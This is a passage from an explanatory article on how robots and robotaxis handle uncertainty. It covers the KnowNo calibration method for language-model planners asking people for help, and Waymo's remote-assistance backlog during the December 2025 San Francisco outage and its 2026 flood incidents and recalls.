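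Suppose someone tells a kitchen robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave, and the counter holds a plastic bowl and a metal one. The language model writes four possible next steps, and the program adds a fifth, "an option not listed here". The model gives each option a probability, and KnowNo keeps every option whose probability is above a threshold. If only one remains, the robot carries it out. If several remain, it asks the person to choose. For example, if the plastic bowl had a probability of 60% and the metal one 30%, a threshold of 20% would leave two options, so the robot would ask.

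KnowNo sets the threshold by conformal calibration on 400 example scenes with known correct answers. For a target of 85%, the threshold is low enough that the remaining options include the correct one in at least 85% of new scenes, if these resemble the calibration scenes. For a task with several steps, KnowNo calibrates on the lowest probability the model gave to any correct step, so the guarantee covers the whole task.

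The table shows results from real robots. In the first task, a mobile robot moved or threw away objects in an office kitchen, with a target of 85%. In the second, a robot arm sorted toy food according to a person's partly unknown preferences, with a target of 75%. The simpler method adds options, starting with the most probable, until their combined probability reaches a set level.

| Task and method | Right plan | Task completed | Asked for help |
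|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen, KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 67% of tasks |
| Kitchen, simpler method | 87% | 75% | 81% of tasks |
| Kitchen, never asking | 62% | 51% | 0% |
| Sorting, KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 58% of steps |
| Sorting, simpler method | 76% | 72% | 72% of steps |
| Sorting, never asking | 41% | 38% | 0% |

Across the experiments, KnowNo needed 10% to 24% less help than the methods compared with it. It still asked for help at least once in 92% of the sorting tasks, where the researchers had deliberately made the instructions ambiguous. The guarantee still holds with a worse language model, but the robot asks for help more often. With GPT-3.5, the rate of requests in the kitchen task rose from 67% to 86%.

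The guarantee covers the choice of a plan, not its execution, which is why the kitchen robot chose correctly in 87% of cases but completed only 76% of the tasks. It also assumes that the person answers correctly and that the text given to the language model fully describes the scene. Ren and colleagues suggest extending the calibration to errors in perception and movement.

The method can still miss confident errors. If a planner at the junction wrongly gave "go" 98% confidence, only that option would pass the threshold and the car would not ask for help, even if the method met its 85% target over all scenes.

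### When every car asks at once

Waiting for an answer is more disruptive for a car at a junction, where it holds up traffic, than for a robot at a kitchen counter. On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out many traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But sometimes a car asked a remote assistant to confirm that it could proceed, and waited for the answer.

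Waymo (2026) told California's Public Utilities Commission that its cars had no notable problems for several hours after the first signals failed around noon. At about 5 pm, requests rose far above normal and answers took longer. Some cars waited at junctions with failed signals, and Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm.

Invented figures show how such a backlog forms. If 20 assistants each need 30 seconds per request, they can answer 40 requests a minute. At 30 requests a minute, they keep up. At 50, the queue grows by 10 every minute, so after half an hour 300 cars are waiting and a new request takes 7.5 minutes to reach an assistant. If requests then fall to 35 a minute, the queue shrinks by only 5 a minute and takes an hour to clear.

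The delay can also lead to more requests. Smith, a law professor who specialises in automated driving, notes in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that some robotaxis were blocking others, so assistants may have needed to free particular cars first. Smith suggests that handling the queue poorly could have caused longer delays than the shortage of assistants alone would have.

Waymo counted 829 cars in the affected area between noon and 11 pm, and 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, including stops in ordinary congestion as well as at dark signals. In more than 96% of these stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. At a city hearing, officials reported that people had to move more than 60 cars, and a supervisor described fire engines and buses stuck behind Waymos (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). The surge also delayed answers on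 Waymo's hotline for emergency services, according to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority.

Experts quoted in Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* at first suspected that the cars had lost their mobile connection. Waymo later pointed to the number of requests instead. Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the event looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software.

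The cars had the right rule for a dark signal, so this is weak evidence that they lacked driving experience. The assumption that few cars would need help at the same time was wrong. An unseen combination could have the same effect if it appeared across a whole city, because cars with the same software would tend to raise alarms together. In the intervention rule, the penalty for asking therefore rises with every car already in the queue.

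Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. It can also tell its cars that an area has lost power, so they don't need to ask a remote assistant at each junction. This means fewer requests, but it also removes a human check. Police were directing traffic at some of the dark junctions, and a car that no longer asks for help there has to recognise an officer's signals by itself. Human checks can fail too, as when a remote assistant wrongly told a Waymo in Austin that a school bus had no active signals.

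### Staying out of the conditions

A company can also keep its cars away from conditions they handle badly. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph limit. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) states that the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, but slowed down instead of stopping. Claims Journal (2026) reports that the water swept the car into a creek in San Antonio, Texas.

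The recall covered 3,791 vehicles. On the day of the accident, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to keep cars from driving where and when faster roads were more likely to flood. It called this an interim remedy, and three weeks later the permanent one was still under development, according to NHTSA's *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026).

Such a restriction takes effect quickly, and engineers can impose it without knowing why the software failed, but they must know where the conditions will occur. In May, another empty Waymo got stuck on a flooded road in Atlanta before the National Weather Service had issued any of the flood alerts that Waymo was monitoring. Waymo then paused service there, and Transport Topics' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk* reports that the suspensions grew to five cities.

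The problem persisted in November, when Waymo paused its service in San Francisco after several cars got stuck on flooded streets and caused traffic jams (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). Five days later, it stopped all service in the city before the next storms arrived (Barmann, 2026, *Monday Morning Headlines*). Rivers compares the flood restrictions with Waymo's withdrawal from freeways after the construction-zone incidents. Smith told Transport Topics that a pause is right in the short term, but a robotaxi service eventually has to work in bad weather.

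Restrictions are harder to apply to unseen combinations because someone has to specify the condition in advance. A company could route its cars around a stadium when police plan to direct traffic there, but not around an officer who steps into a junction after a crash. Cars that avoid such scenes also can't record them, so engineers have to get the missing examples another way before they can retrain the controller.
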